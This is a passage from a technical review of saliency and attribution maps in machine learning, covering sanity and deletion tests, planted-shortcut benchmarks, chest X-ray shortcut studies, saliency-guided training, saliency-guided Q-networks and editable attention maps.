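Passing the check is also weak evidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as the bare minimum for any explanation method. For example, a heat map of random noise, generated using the network's weights as the seed, would change whenever the weights changed. It would therefore pass both tests, but it would be useless for understanding the network's decisions. Input gradients also pass, even though the cubic function from earlier has a gradient of zero for a tag that changes the output by 1.

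### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests, like the one Hundal and colleagues ran, assess behaviour more directly because they change the input and measure the output. Quintin Pope was disappointed that Ross and colleagues had compared their gradients with LIME instead of running a test like this. Researchers still rely on such tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which rewards a vision-language model for better maps, reports that its maps match or beat those from earlier methods on deletion tests and on insertion tests, which restore the highest-ranked parts of the input first.

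Tests that remove one region at a time can miss a shortcut that appears twice. Suppose an X-ray has two hospital tags, $x_2$ and $x_3$, both equal to 1, and the model's output is $x_1 + \max(x_2, x_3)$. Deleting both tags lowers the output by 1, but deleting either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so the test would find that neither tag matters.

Covering part of an image with a black rectangle also adds a new feature to the image. If no training image contained such a rectangle, the network's confidence might fall because of the rectangle itself rather than what it covers.

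### Planting the answer

Planting a shortcut avoids some of this guesswork. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a film review on which common methods disagreed badly. The word "eastwood" scored highest of any word in one type of gradient map, lowest in LIME's map, and near the middle under integrated gradients.

To find out which methods to trust, they added made-up words to real datasets. In one version, the label depended on the order of two such words. They also put single made-up words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither word alone predicted the label. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

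Bastings and colleagues then confirmed that the models used the shortcut. On test sets where every text contained it, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts could reveal the label. The researchers could now measure how many of a map's top-ranked words were planted, and how far down the ranking the last planted word appeared.

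Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for the language model BERT. Small choices, such as how to combine the numbers that represent a word into one score, could change the results significantly.

A good score on this test applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones, which were individual words that determined the label perfectly. Even a map with a perfect score may not reveal the rule. If it highlights both made-up words, a reader still wouldn't know that their order matters.

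### Two networks that ought to have different maps

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut of this more difficult kind. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. They trained two networks of the same type. The first network's grids also had red squares that were not left of the circle, so it had to learn what "left of" means. In the second network's grids, every red square was left of the circle, so it could answer by counting all the red squares.

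The second network was 100% accurate on its own type of grid and 49% accurate on the first network's. On certain questions with two reference objects ("left of the blue circle and above the red square"), its accuracy was only 8%. It still correctly answered every question that didn't involve position.

The researchers then checked whether explanation methods could distinguish the two networks. One measure was the share of a map's total score that fell on the objects relevant to the question. For MultiViz, this share was about 0.44 for both networks. For MultiSHAP, which extends Shapley values to pairs of words and image regions, it was 0.616 for the sound network and 0.689 for the shortcut network, so someone using the MultiSHAP maps to choose between them would have picked the shortcut network.

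This measure is a little unfair to the maps. All the red squares on the shortcut network's own grids are relevant, so a network that counts them uses the right objects for the wrong reason, and a faithful map could score well. Belsare and colleagues also treat any highlighting of the extra red squares as an error, on the grounds that altering one can't change the answer. Removing one can't, but moving one to the left of the circle can. A network that checks the position of every red square may well depend on all of them.

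Even so, testing the shortcut network on different grids exposed the problem immediately, while the maps barely separated the two networks.

### X-rays with the correlation reversed

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) directly tested the assumption behind map correction, which they had initially believed. If networks fail in new hospitals because they rely on the wrong anatomy, training them to rely on the right anatomy should improve both their maps and their accuracy.

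They trained the same type of network in six ways, with ten random starts for each. Every dataset had a shortcut that they reversed in the validation and test images, so a network that followed it would have an AUC below 0.5. To measure map quality, they selected the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the expert's mask contained, and calculated their intersection over union (IoU) with the mask.

One of the six methods was ordinary training and another was the Ross penalty. A third, GradMask, penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, $s_0$ and $s_1$, outside the mask $M$:

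$$L_{GradMask} = L_{task} + \lambda\,\Big\|(1-M)\odot\frac{\partial |s_0 - s_1|}{\partial x}\Big\|_2$$

Unlike the Ross penalty, this doesn't automatically vanish when a network is 50% sure. A fourth method, ActDiff, uses no attribution map. It shuffles the pixels outside the mask to make an altered image $x_{masked}$, then penalizes any difference in the network's internal description $h$ of the two images:

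$$L_{ActDiff} = L_{task} + \lambda\,\|h(x_{masked}) - h(x)\|_2$$

The adversarial method has a similar aim. It trains a second network to detect from $h$ whether the image was altered, and trains the first network to prevent this. The last method, Masked, trains on the altered images and tests on normal ones.

The synthetic task was to tell images with one cross from images with two, while a small box in a bottom corner gave away the answer during training. The ordinary network followed the box and had an AUC of 0. Masked, ActDiff and the adversarial method all learned the real task. GradMask and the Ross penalty stopped the network from following the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Overall, AUC and overlap rose together, as the researchers had expected. (The Masked networks were an exception, since they did well although their maps still highlighted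 the box.)

The first X-ray task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, when 90% of the training data followed a link between the disease and the imaging site. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.93 without this link and 0.70 with it. GradMask raised the lower figure to 0.74 (overlap 0.74) and ActDiff raised it to 0.73. Both also improved the maps, but their AUC gains are no larger than the variation between runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on them. The Ross penalty lowered AUC to 0.57 (overlap 0.57). The Masked networks had a higher AUC than the ordinary ones, but their maps highlighted the shoulders even more.

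The pneumonia task gave a clearer result. In the training images, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view (for example, X-rays taken from the front rather than the back), while most of those in the test images came from the other view.

| Training method | AUC, with shortcut | Overlap, with shortcut | AUC, no shortcut | Overlap, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
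| Masked | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ross penalty | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

With the shortcut present, GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was no better than chance. Masked had the worst maps and a higher AUC than GradMask, but its AUC varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.16) that it may not be better than chance either. ActDiff had the best AUC, with maps only slightly better than those from ordinary training. Across the six methods, the correlation between AUC and overlap is about −0.07.

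GradMask did change the network's behaviour, however. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means that it was following the reversed shortcut. GradMask mostly stopped that, but it didn't get the network to recognize pneumonia. The table is therefore stronger evidence that behaviour can improve without the map improving than that the map can improve without behaviour changing.

### Why the maps and the scores came apart

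Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be "spatially defined", meaning that the shortcut might have no location for a mask to exclude. This is plausible for the pneumonia task, because the view affects the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A network that relies only on the lungs can still use the view, just as a network that relies only on a coloured digit can still classify it by colour.

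Noisy gradients are unlikely to be the only reason the researchers found no evidence of a relationship in the real X-rays. They had to remove a layer from the standard network because it made the maps unusable, and they smoothed the gradient maps before scoring them. They also made occlusion maps by hiding one square of the image at a time, which uses no gradients, and still reached this conclusion.

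Coarse masks probably explain part of this. The pneumonia masks were bounding boxes, and the score requires the map to fill the whole box, so a network that correctly used one small patch of infected lung would be marked down. Even GradMask's overlap of 0.22 means only about 36% of the highlighted pixels were inside the boxes, so all of these maps were poor by this standard.

Tuning is a more serious problem. The search set the Ross penalty's weight to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, which may explain why the results are almost identical to those of ordinary training. The highest value allowed was 10, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000 (though the two versions may not be on the same scale). *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022), which favours map correction, also reports difficulty in choosing settings for competing methods that suited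 both the accuracy loss and the map loss.

ActDiff has the opposite problem. In a wider search, the best penalty weight for the pneumonia task was about $10^{-12}$, practically zero, yet AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights. A simpler explanation is that this network trained with a learning rate almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's. Training an ordinary network at the same low rate would test this. If it did equally well, the masks would explain little of ActDiff's success.

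The good results also depended on validation images in which the shortcut was reversed. When the validation images had the same skew as the training images, and the researchers set every penalty weight to 1, all six methods scored below chance on the pneumonia test, with a best AUC of 0.43.

Tuning could therefore change which method looks best. You still couldn't judge these networks by their maps, because a network that improved through a lower learning rate would be another example of better behaviour without a much better map. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* found something similar by altering the training images. Its methods improved both accuracy and the maps' focus on causal features, but that focus correlated only weakly with good generalization.

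### When maps do reveal a shortcut

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan of MIT are more optimistic in *Explanation Alignment*. They average the agreement between maps and human annotations over a dataset and report it alongside accuracy. They measure agreement by overlap and by a simpler score, the pointing game, which counts how often the map's highest-scoring point is inside the human mask.

One network was trained on digits with a square whose colour identified the digit, and another on digits with randomly coloured squares. On test images where the colour still matched the digit, the first was 99.6% accurate and the second 98.1%, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the network that used the shortcut. In the attribution maps, however, the highest-scoring point was on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the shortcut network, compared with 69.9% for the other. When the colours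 were random, the shortcut network's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

They found the same pattern with photographs of smiling faces, where black hair was correlated with smiling in the biased training data. The biased network's highest-scoring point was never on the mouth, compared with 26.3% of images for a network trained on balanced data.

These results don't contradict the X-ray study. Bang and colleagues compared uncorrected networks that had learned from different data. Viviano and colleagues' uncorrected networks show the same pattern on the pneumonia task, where overlap was 0.26 without the shortcut and 0.13 with it. Overlap no longer tracked AUC among the networks that the researchers had tried to correct. GradMask recovered about 70% of the lost overlap but only about half of the lost AUC, while ActDiff recovered 15% of the overlap and 86% of the AUC. A map may therefore be useful for finding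 a problem but unreliable for confirming that training has solved it.

Judging a network by its attribution map can also raise false alarms. Bang and colleagues trained three networks on the balanced face data, and all were 92–93% accurate. The map's highest-scoring point was on the mouth in 84% of images for one network but only 0.2% for another, which mostly used the nose. Anyone who expected a smile detector to use the mouth would have rejected the network that used the nose, along with the biased one.

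The study's evidence about shortcuts comes from these small comparisons. It also examined 195 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and found that some accurate networks agreed poorly with human annotations while some inaccurate ones agreed well. Agreement also didn't predict how well a network transferred to another image collection, CIFAR-100, though the researchers note that CIFAR-100's small, simple images may not require the same kind of reasoning.

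Hong and colleagues credit better maps for ALIGN's transfer to new data. After training on LabelMe, ALIGN reached 96.6% accuracy on Caltech101, compared with 91.9% for the strongest rival. But maps and accuracy can both improve without one causing the other. Ying and colleagues found with VisFIS that plausible maps correlate with correct answers only when the maps are also faithful.

### Pope's stress test

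A map that works on ordinary networks might fail once training starts to optimize it. Pope thinks the main bottleneck in finding better maps is evaluating their robustness, and he proposes a stress test designed to make them fail. The test marks and penalizes every useful feature, so the network can improve its accuracy only by using those features in a way the map doesn't show. Accuracy should therefore fall further when the map is better.

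Two invented functions show how different maps could fail this test. Let $x_2$ be a tag that determines the label, equal to 0 or 1, and let $x_3$ be an uninformative input that always equals 1. The first function is the tag's part of the earlier cubic, $3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3$. The second is

$$f = x_2\,x_3^9$$

Both functions output 0 without the tag and 1 with it, so both classify perfectly. The cubic hides the tag from input gradients but not from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. In the second function, the gradient for the tag is 1, but its integrated-gradients score is only

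$$\int_0^1 a^9\,da = 0.1$$

The other 0.9 goes to $x_3$, which never changes and so can't explain any difference between patients. A larger exponent would make the tag's score even smaller. A penalty on either type of map could therefore push a network towards a function that uses the tag but hides it from that map, although deleting the tag would reveal its use in both cases.

Ross and colleagues nearly ran this test in their last round on the tiny colour images, but the extreme penalty weight they used made the result ambiguous.

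The datasets from Bastings and colleagues would allow a cleaner version of this test. In their synthetic texts, only the planted words reveal the label, so it's easy to mark every useful feature. If a penalty on those words reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 50%, the map would have passed. To check that the drop wasn't caused by an excessive penalty, you could apply the same penalty weight to an equal number of irrelevant words, which should leave accuracy almost unchanged.

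The test would be much harder to run on real X-rays. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most patches of an NIH image, so a mask that covered every feature useful for identifying the hospital would have to cover most of the image, including the lungs.

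## Training a model to depend on its own map

Quintin Pope's stress test is a way to search for a map that describes any network, even one that training has pushed away from the map. Pope began his review assuming that oversight needed such a map. By the end, he thought it was probably a good idea to also train the model until the map describes it. He reasoned that ordinary training from random starting weights is unlikely to produce the most interpretable network possible, so there should be room for improvement. He had also noticed that most methods in the field skip this step and bring fairly small gains on realistic tasks, while the best-performing ones often include it.

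This training can rule out some errors in a map, though Pope doesn't claim that it makes the map correct. A good map has to meet certain conditions, and training can enforce them. For example, disturbing the low-scoring parts of an input should affect the output less than disturbing the high-scoring parts.

### Removing what the map scores low

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, built a training method around roughly this condition. For each batch of examples, the program computes the input gradient and ranks the input values by it. It then replaces the lowest-ranked values with random ones from the same range. In the image experiments, this meant half of all the values. The network processes both the original input $X$ and the altered input $\tilde X$, and training reduces

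$$L = \ell\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The first term is the label loss. The second grows as the predicted probabilities for the two inputs move apart, so training pushes the network to give the same answer without the low-scoring half. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ worked well in all the experiments. The program computes new gradients for every batch, so the set of removed values changes as the network changes.

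Training a model to depend on its own map doesn't require people to mark which parts of the input matter. The sufficiency objective in VisFIS also hides part of the input and requires the model to answer correctly from the rest, but people choose which part to keep.

This loss can detect a dependence that a gradient penalty misses. In the earlier cubic function, $f = x_1 + 3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3$, the gradient with respect to the hospital tag $x_2$ is zero at both training values, so saliency-guided training would rank the tag lowest and replace it with a random value. If that value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean squared change in the output is 13/35, or about 0.37, so the second term is no longer zero. Training can reduce this term by making the network ignore the tag, or by giving the tag a steeper slope so that it ranks high enough to stay in the altered input. Both make the map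 more faithful, but only the first stops the diagnosis from depending on the hospital.

Accuracy hardly changed in the experiments, going from 92.0% to 91.5% on a collection of small photographs and from 96.6% to 96.9% on bird species. The maps improved more. When Ismail and colleagues deleted pixels from handwritten digits in the order the map ranked them, accuracy fell much faster for the network trained with the new loss than for an ordinary one. The area under the accuracy curve was 1,818 instead of 3,360, and fine-tuning an ordinary network with the new loss reduced it to 2,259. They ran this deletion test only on digits, where deleted pixels can safely be replaced with black.

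Results on text were mixed. On film reviews, removing the words that the gradient map ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. On a fact-checking dataset, the average drops were 0.008 and 0.007.

For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the method mostly made the maps worse. Ismail and colleagues tested six kinds of map on synthetic time series in which they knew which values were informative. Precision in picking out those values fell for five of the six. Recall fell for four of the six in their table of averages, although they write in their supplement that it improved.

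Training on the small photographs also took about 3.3 times as long. These tests all evaluated the maps or ordinary accuracy. None involved a known shortcut or data from a different source, so a doctor can't use them to judge whether the network would work better in another hospital.

### An agent that predicts its own map

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, did test behaviour under changed conditions. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Many agents estimate a Q-value, which is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

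$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Bertoin and colleagues' agents take only images as input and learn with the soft actor-critic algorithm. Its critic estimates Q-values, and its actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. The actor and critic share an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers.

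Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) add two losses, and both use a map of the critic. Guided backpropagation scores each pixel's influence on the Q-value. The program then makes a mask, $M_\rho$, that keeps the top 5% of pixels, or the top 2% in some tasks. The consistency loss compares the Q-values for the full image and the masked one:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s\odot M_\rho(s,a),\,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

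This serves the same purpose as the second term in Ismail and colleagues' loss, but it sets the removed pixels to zero instead of randomizing them.

The auxiliary loss trains the network to predict the mask:

$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\text{BCE}\big(\hat M(\tau(s),a),\; M_\rho(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ blends a random photograph into the image, and $\hat M$ is a prediction from some extra layers. The network gets the blended image and must predict which pixels mattered in the clean one, so the encoder must preserve that information whatever is in the background. Bertoin and colleagues describe the two losses as a virtuous circle. The consistency loss sharpens the maps, which makes them better targets for the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss then improves the encoder and therefore the maps.

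The agents trained for 500,000 steps on five simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and catching a ball in a cup. The background was fixed throughout training. In the hard test, videos replaced the background, the ground and the shadows. SGQN averaged 748 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 468 for the next best method, SVEA, and 125 for plain soft actor-critic. SVEA trains its critic on images with random photographs blended in, so the blending alone can't explain SGQN's lead.

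They also tested each loss separately. These are average scores over the five tasks (for two of the methods, the hard scores differ by a point from those in the main comparison):

| Added to soft actor-critic | Training background | Easy test | Hard test | Hard score as a share of training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| Consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
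| Map prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| Both | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

The plain agents were weak even with the training background, so part of the gain comes from better learning. But the share of the score that agents kept on the hard test also rose, from 23% to 80%. If the gains from the two losses had only added up, the hard score would have been 611, so the losses seem to be more effective in combination.

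The test with new backgrounds is good evidence that SGQN agents rely much less on the background, which is mostly what their maps score low, but it isn't evidence that a person could control the agent by correcting its map. Training uses no human-made masks. The layers that produce the predicted map branch off from the critic, and the actor doesn't use their output, so overwriting the map at run time wouldn't change the agent's actions. A person could intervene during training by replacing $M_\rho$ with a hand-drawn mask, but Bertoin and colleagues don't edit a map in any of their experiments, including those in the appendices, so the study doesn't test Pope's proposal.

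### Looking for the confounder

Pope called the gains "shockingly large" and suspected a confounder, though he didn't name one. He thought that if there was no confounder, the method was probably a significant advance.

The most obvious gap is the lack of a control with random masks. Bertoin and colleagues argue in an appendix that the first masks are close to random, and that this does no harm because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. An agent trained to give the same Q-value with a random 95% of the pixels missing might also become less sensitive to backgrounds. In visual question answering, two methods worked as well with random maps as with human ones.

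Some of SGQN's success might also come from guided backpropagation's built-in tendency to trace edges, rather than from what the critic had learned. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, its maps mostly traced edges even in networks with random weights. If the same holds for these agents, even the first masks would tend to outline whatever has sharp edges, which in a simple simulated scene could well be the figure the agent has to control. Using masks from an untrained network or a plain edge filter instead would test this.

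Bertoin and colleagues also used some human judgement to set the mask's size. They chose the share of pixels to keep after "a quick visual search" of masks at different settings. On the pole-balancing task, keeping 5% of the pixels instead of 2% lowered the hard score from 569 to 457.

A later study partly supports the method. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critic on both clean and altered images and applied a consistency loss to both, without map prediction. Their agents averaged 733 on the same hard test, almost as much as SGQN. So the consistency loss seems to work for other researchers too, and predicting the map may be unnecessary if the critic also trains on altered images. The study isn't a full replication, though, because its scores for SGQN match the original ones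 down to the standard deviations and were probably copied.

SGQN did less well on other tasks. In Bertoin and colleagues' two tasks with a simulated robot arm, SGQN had the best average on both, but in one of the three test settings for inserting a peg, it did worse than every other method, including plain soft actor-critic. In Sun and colleagues' robot experiments, SGQN beat SVEA in training, by 77.4 to 65.7, but lost to it in the easy test (36.7 to 48.5) and the hard test (42.0 to 46.7). In a driving simulator, SGQN travelled further than plain soft actor-critic in new weather (208 compared with 177), but this was only 34% of its training distance, while the plain agent kept 38% of its own. *RL-ViGen*, a broader benchmark from 2023, similarly found no algorithm that could handle every task and every type of visual change.

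Sun and colleagues also measured how well each agent's map picked out the task-relevant pixels in the hard test. The F1 score was 0.463 for SGQN and 0.462 for SVEA, although SGQN's average task score was 280 points higher. On a second measure, AUC, SGQN scored 0.862 and SVEA 0.833. As with the X-ray networks, behaviour could improve a lot with very little improvement in the map.

There is a further complication for anyone who wants to oversee an agent this way, which is that the map describes the critic, while the actor chooses the actions. Sun and colleagues found that SGQN's action choices still differed considerably between training and test images. When they added a loss that makes the actor choose similarly on clean and altered images, their own method's average rose from 733 to 819. (The theorem they offer in support can't be right as printed. Its bound on the lost reward shrinks to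 zero as $\gamma$ approaches 0, but an agent that values only immediate reward still loses some by choosing a worse action.)

Researchers are still building on the idea. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses masks computed from a value function's gradients to train an encoder before the agent has a particular task. In *DeGuV* (2025), the agent encodes the masked image itself, so the mask is part of the computation that produces the action.

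### When the mask keeps the shortcut

Saliency-guided training takes its mask from the model, so the mask contains no outside information about which features should matter. If the model already relies on a shortcut, the mask will keep the features that the shortcut uses.

Suppose that a real sign of disease, $x_1$, and a hospital tag, $x_2$, are both 1 for every sick patient in the training data and both 0 for every healthy one. A network computes $f = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$. It outputs 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy, so the label loss is zero and ordinary training would leave the weights alone. Now add a consistency loss that sets the lower-scoring input to zero and requires the same output. The real sign has the smaller gradient, so that is the input it removes. For a sick patient, the loss becomes

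$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda w_1^2$$

This is lowest at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. Training has removed the sign of disease from the model and kept the tag. A sick patient without a tag now scores 0, the same as a healthy one. Before, the sick patient scored 0.4 and the healthy one 0, so the network could still have ranked them correctly.

The map has improved by the usual tests. It is $(0, 1)$, which describes the new network exactly, and deleting the low-scoring input no longer changes the output. But the loss amplifies whichever dependence is already larger, so if the network had started with a weight of 0.6 on the real sign instead, the same loss would have removed its dependence on the tag. Ross and colleagues' networks relied heavily on their planted shortcuts after ordinary training, so the larger dependence would often be on the shortcut.

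Bertoin and colleagues' appendix on early masks doesn't settle this. They argue, plausibly, that the early masks leave enough information for the critic to learn correct Q-values. But they acknowledge that many Q-functions fit the training images equally well and that few of those will generalize. Among these, the consistency loss favours functions that use a small share of the pixels, so it would favour one that relies on a metal tag, which takes up very few.

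Their benchmark is also a weak test of this problem. Because the training background is fixed, it can't help the agent much in predicting which actions will earn reward. The ground and shadows may help more, since a shadow moves with the body. But the tests mostly measure whether the agent ignores irrelevant pixels, which is easier than giving up a feature that predicts reward in training. One chest X-ray method in Pope's review treats these as separate problems, using saliency-guided training on the hypothesis that it filters out irrelevant features, and adding adversarial training to deal with shortcuts.

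Two related methods have the same limitation. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that maps are often unfaithful because models react to the removal of unimportant distractors. Its method adapts models until they no longer react this way. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains a network to output a small set of inputs with each prediction, chosen so that holding those inputs constant is enough to keep the prediction the same. For the network that uses only the tag, the correct set would be the tag alone, so the explanation would be faithful even though the diagnosis was bad.

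Training needs information from outside the model to break the circle. SGQN gets some from the random photographs, which build in the assumption that the background shouldn't matter. They would help with a shortcut in the background but not with one on the figure. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) uses the agent's rewards. It compares similar situations that led to different total rewards and trains the agent's attention towards the features that distinguish them. This is a better signal than the agent's own map, but the agent could still learn a shortcut that predicts reward during training.

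A person can also supply the missing information, and a model that fits its map might be easier for them to correct. The tag is much more obvious in a map of $(0, 1)$ than in a map of $(0.4, 0.6)$, and a doctor who sees it could penalize the model for relying on it. Pope's recommendation makes most sense as preparation for this kind of correction. Neither Ismail and colleagues nor Bertoin and colleagues tried both training a model to fit its map and having a person correct it.

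### Changing the game instead of the pixels

The person would still have to interpret the map correctly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had interpreted the maps of game-playing agents. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims that used such maps as evidence, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

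Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of their own by changing the game. Most maps are made by altering pixels, which can produce pictures that the game never would. The researchers instead used versions of two Atari games whose internal state they could edit, so they could move an object and have the game draw the new picture. They trained one type of agent in the usual way and made three kinds of map.

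In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim through such tunnels. If the agent recognized tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended heavily on where the gap was.

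The other tests used Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Nearby enemies seemed to stand out more in the maps, as you'd expect if the agent was watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its score in the map ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers repositioned the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, so the apparent pattern was at best very weak.

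The maps also highlighted the displayed game score, often as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues tried holding the score constant, counting it down, resetting it at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, so the score did matter, as the map suggested. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same under all four changes, and differences in the highlight correlated only weakly with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The researchers couldn't tell from the map how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward most.

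A consistency loss would also protect this kind of feature. The displayed score ranks among the most important parts of the image, so a mask like SGQN's could well keep it, and training might then make the agent depend on it more.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers should then test by experiment. Bertoin and colleagues cite this study but judge their own maps by eye. They do take the sensible precaution of including two map methods they hadn't used in training, because a measure that becomes a target may stop being a good measure. A stricter check would be to move objects around in an SGQN agent's world to see whether the highlighted pixels affect the agent's actions in the way an overseer would guess from the map.

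## Models that compute with the map, so that editing it changes the output

A mediating map lies on the path from input to output, unlike the map that SGQN predicts. A doctor who erases the hospital tag from a mediating map can therefore change the model's diagnosis of the current case without retraining the model.

### The Attention Branch Network

*Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) splits an ordinary image classifier in two and puts a map between the parts. The first part, the feature extractor, turns the picture into a grid of features, with many numbers (channels) at each position.

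A new attention branch takes this grid as input and produces one map for each class. Averaging a class's map over all positions gives a score for that class, so the branch produces its own classification. Another layer merges the class maps into a single map, and a sigmoid function restricts its values to between 0 and 1, giving the map $M(x)$.

The second half of the original classifier, now called the perception branch, receives the features multiplied by the map and makes the final prediction. Fukui and colleagues tried two ways of multiplying:

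$$g'_c(x) = M(x)\,g_c(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad g'_c(x) = \big(1+M(x)\big)\,g_c(x)$$

Here $g_c$ is channel $c$ of the features. Training minimizes the sum of the two branches' label losses and uses no human maps.

Both versions beat the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an error rate of 24.1% without a map, 23.3% with the first version and 22.8% with the second. The second version had a lower error rate than the first at four of the five network sizes, so Fukui and colleagues made it their default.

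That default is awkward for anyone editing the map. A zero removes the features at that position in the first version, but in the second it leaves them at their original strength, and a one only doubles them. For example, the earlier model with two gates becomes $f = 2(1+m_1)x_1 + 3(1+m_2)x_2$ in the second version, where $x_2$ is the hospital tag. At $x = (1,1)$ with both gates at 1, the output is 10. Setting $m_2$ to zero lowers it only to 7, because the tag still contributes 3.

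### Editing the map by hand

In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when people edit these maps. They trained a 152-layer version on ImageNet and picked 1,000 validation images that it misclassified. For each image, they laid the 14×14 map over the photograph, redrew the map to highlight the labelled object, and reran the perception branch with the edited map. In one photograph of a dog and a ball, the map had highlighted the ball and the network had answered "soccer ball". When they moved the highlight to the dog, the answer changed to "Dalmatian".

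Editing corrected 168 of the 1,000 answers. The pictures and the network's weights stayed the same, so the edits must have caused the changes. The other 832 answers stayed wrong, even though the editors knew the right label. If the network used the default multiplication, the editors could not lower the ball's strength below normal, which might explain some of the failures.

The 168 corrections may also overstate how well the edits worked. The network had misclassified every image before the edits, so no edit could turn a right answer into a wrong one. For 81% of the images, the correct label was already among the network's top five answers, and any small edit might have corrected some of those. Random edits of the same size would show how many, but Mitsuhara and colleagues didn't try them.

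They then used edited maps for training. Forty-three people edited 30,917 maps, about 720 each, for training images that the network had misclassified. These came from the 100 ImageNet categories with the lowest accuracy. The editors added or removed highlighting by dragging a mouse, and could check the network's top three answers as they worked. The training loss was

$$L = L_{att} + L_{per} + \gamma\,\|M'(x) - M(x)\|_2$$

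where $L_{att}$ and $L_{per}$ are the label losses of the two branches, $M'$ is the edited map and $\gamma$ is a weight. Training updated both branches but not the feature extractor. It therefore couldn't remove a shortcut from the features, only change how the branches weighted and used them.

The same method also used maps from other sources. For bird species, the maps came from circles that people had drawn around the regions they used to tell two species apart. For retinal disease, they came from doctors' outlines on a set of 201 images. These are the accuracies, in percent, without and with training on the human maps:

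| Task | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet categories | 91.6 → 93.8 | 92.4 → 92.6 | 88.8 → 89.2 |
| Birds, trained from scratch | 32.4 → 37.0 | 31.0 → 38.2 | 31.7 → 37.4 |
| Birds, pretrained network | 63.6 → 64.7 | 68.3 → 69.3 | 71.7 → 72.1 |
| Retinal disease | 95.3 → 96.9 | 96.9 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 99.2 |

Accuracy rose every time, but some of the gains are tiny. If the test used ImageNet's usual 50 validation images per category, the gains in the first row are 11, 1 and 2 images out of 500. On all 100 categories, editing 30,917 maps raised the 152-layer network's accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points, or about 14 images out of 5,000.

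The gains are much larger for networks trained from scratch on bird images. However, the study has no control with random or shuffled maps. It also doesn't test a known shortcut, so it doesn't show whether training on edited maps would stop a network from using a hospital tag.

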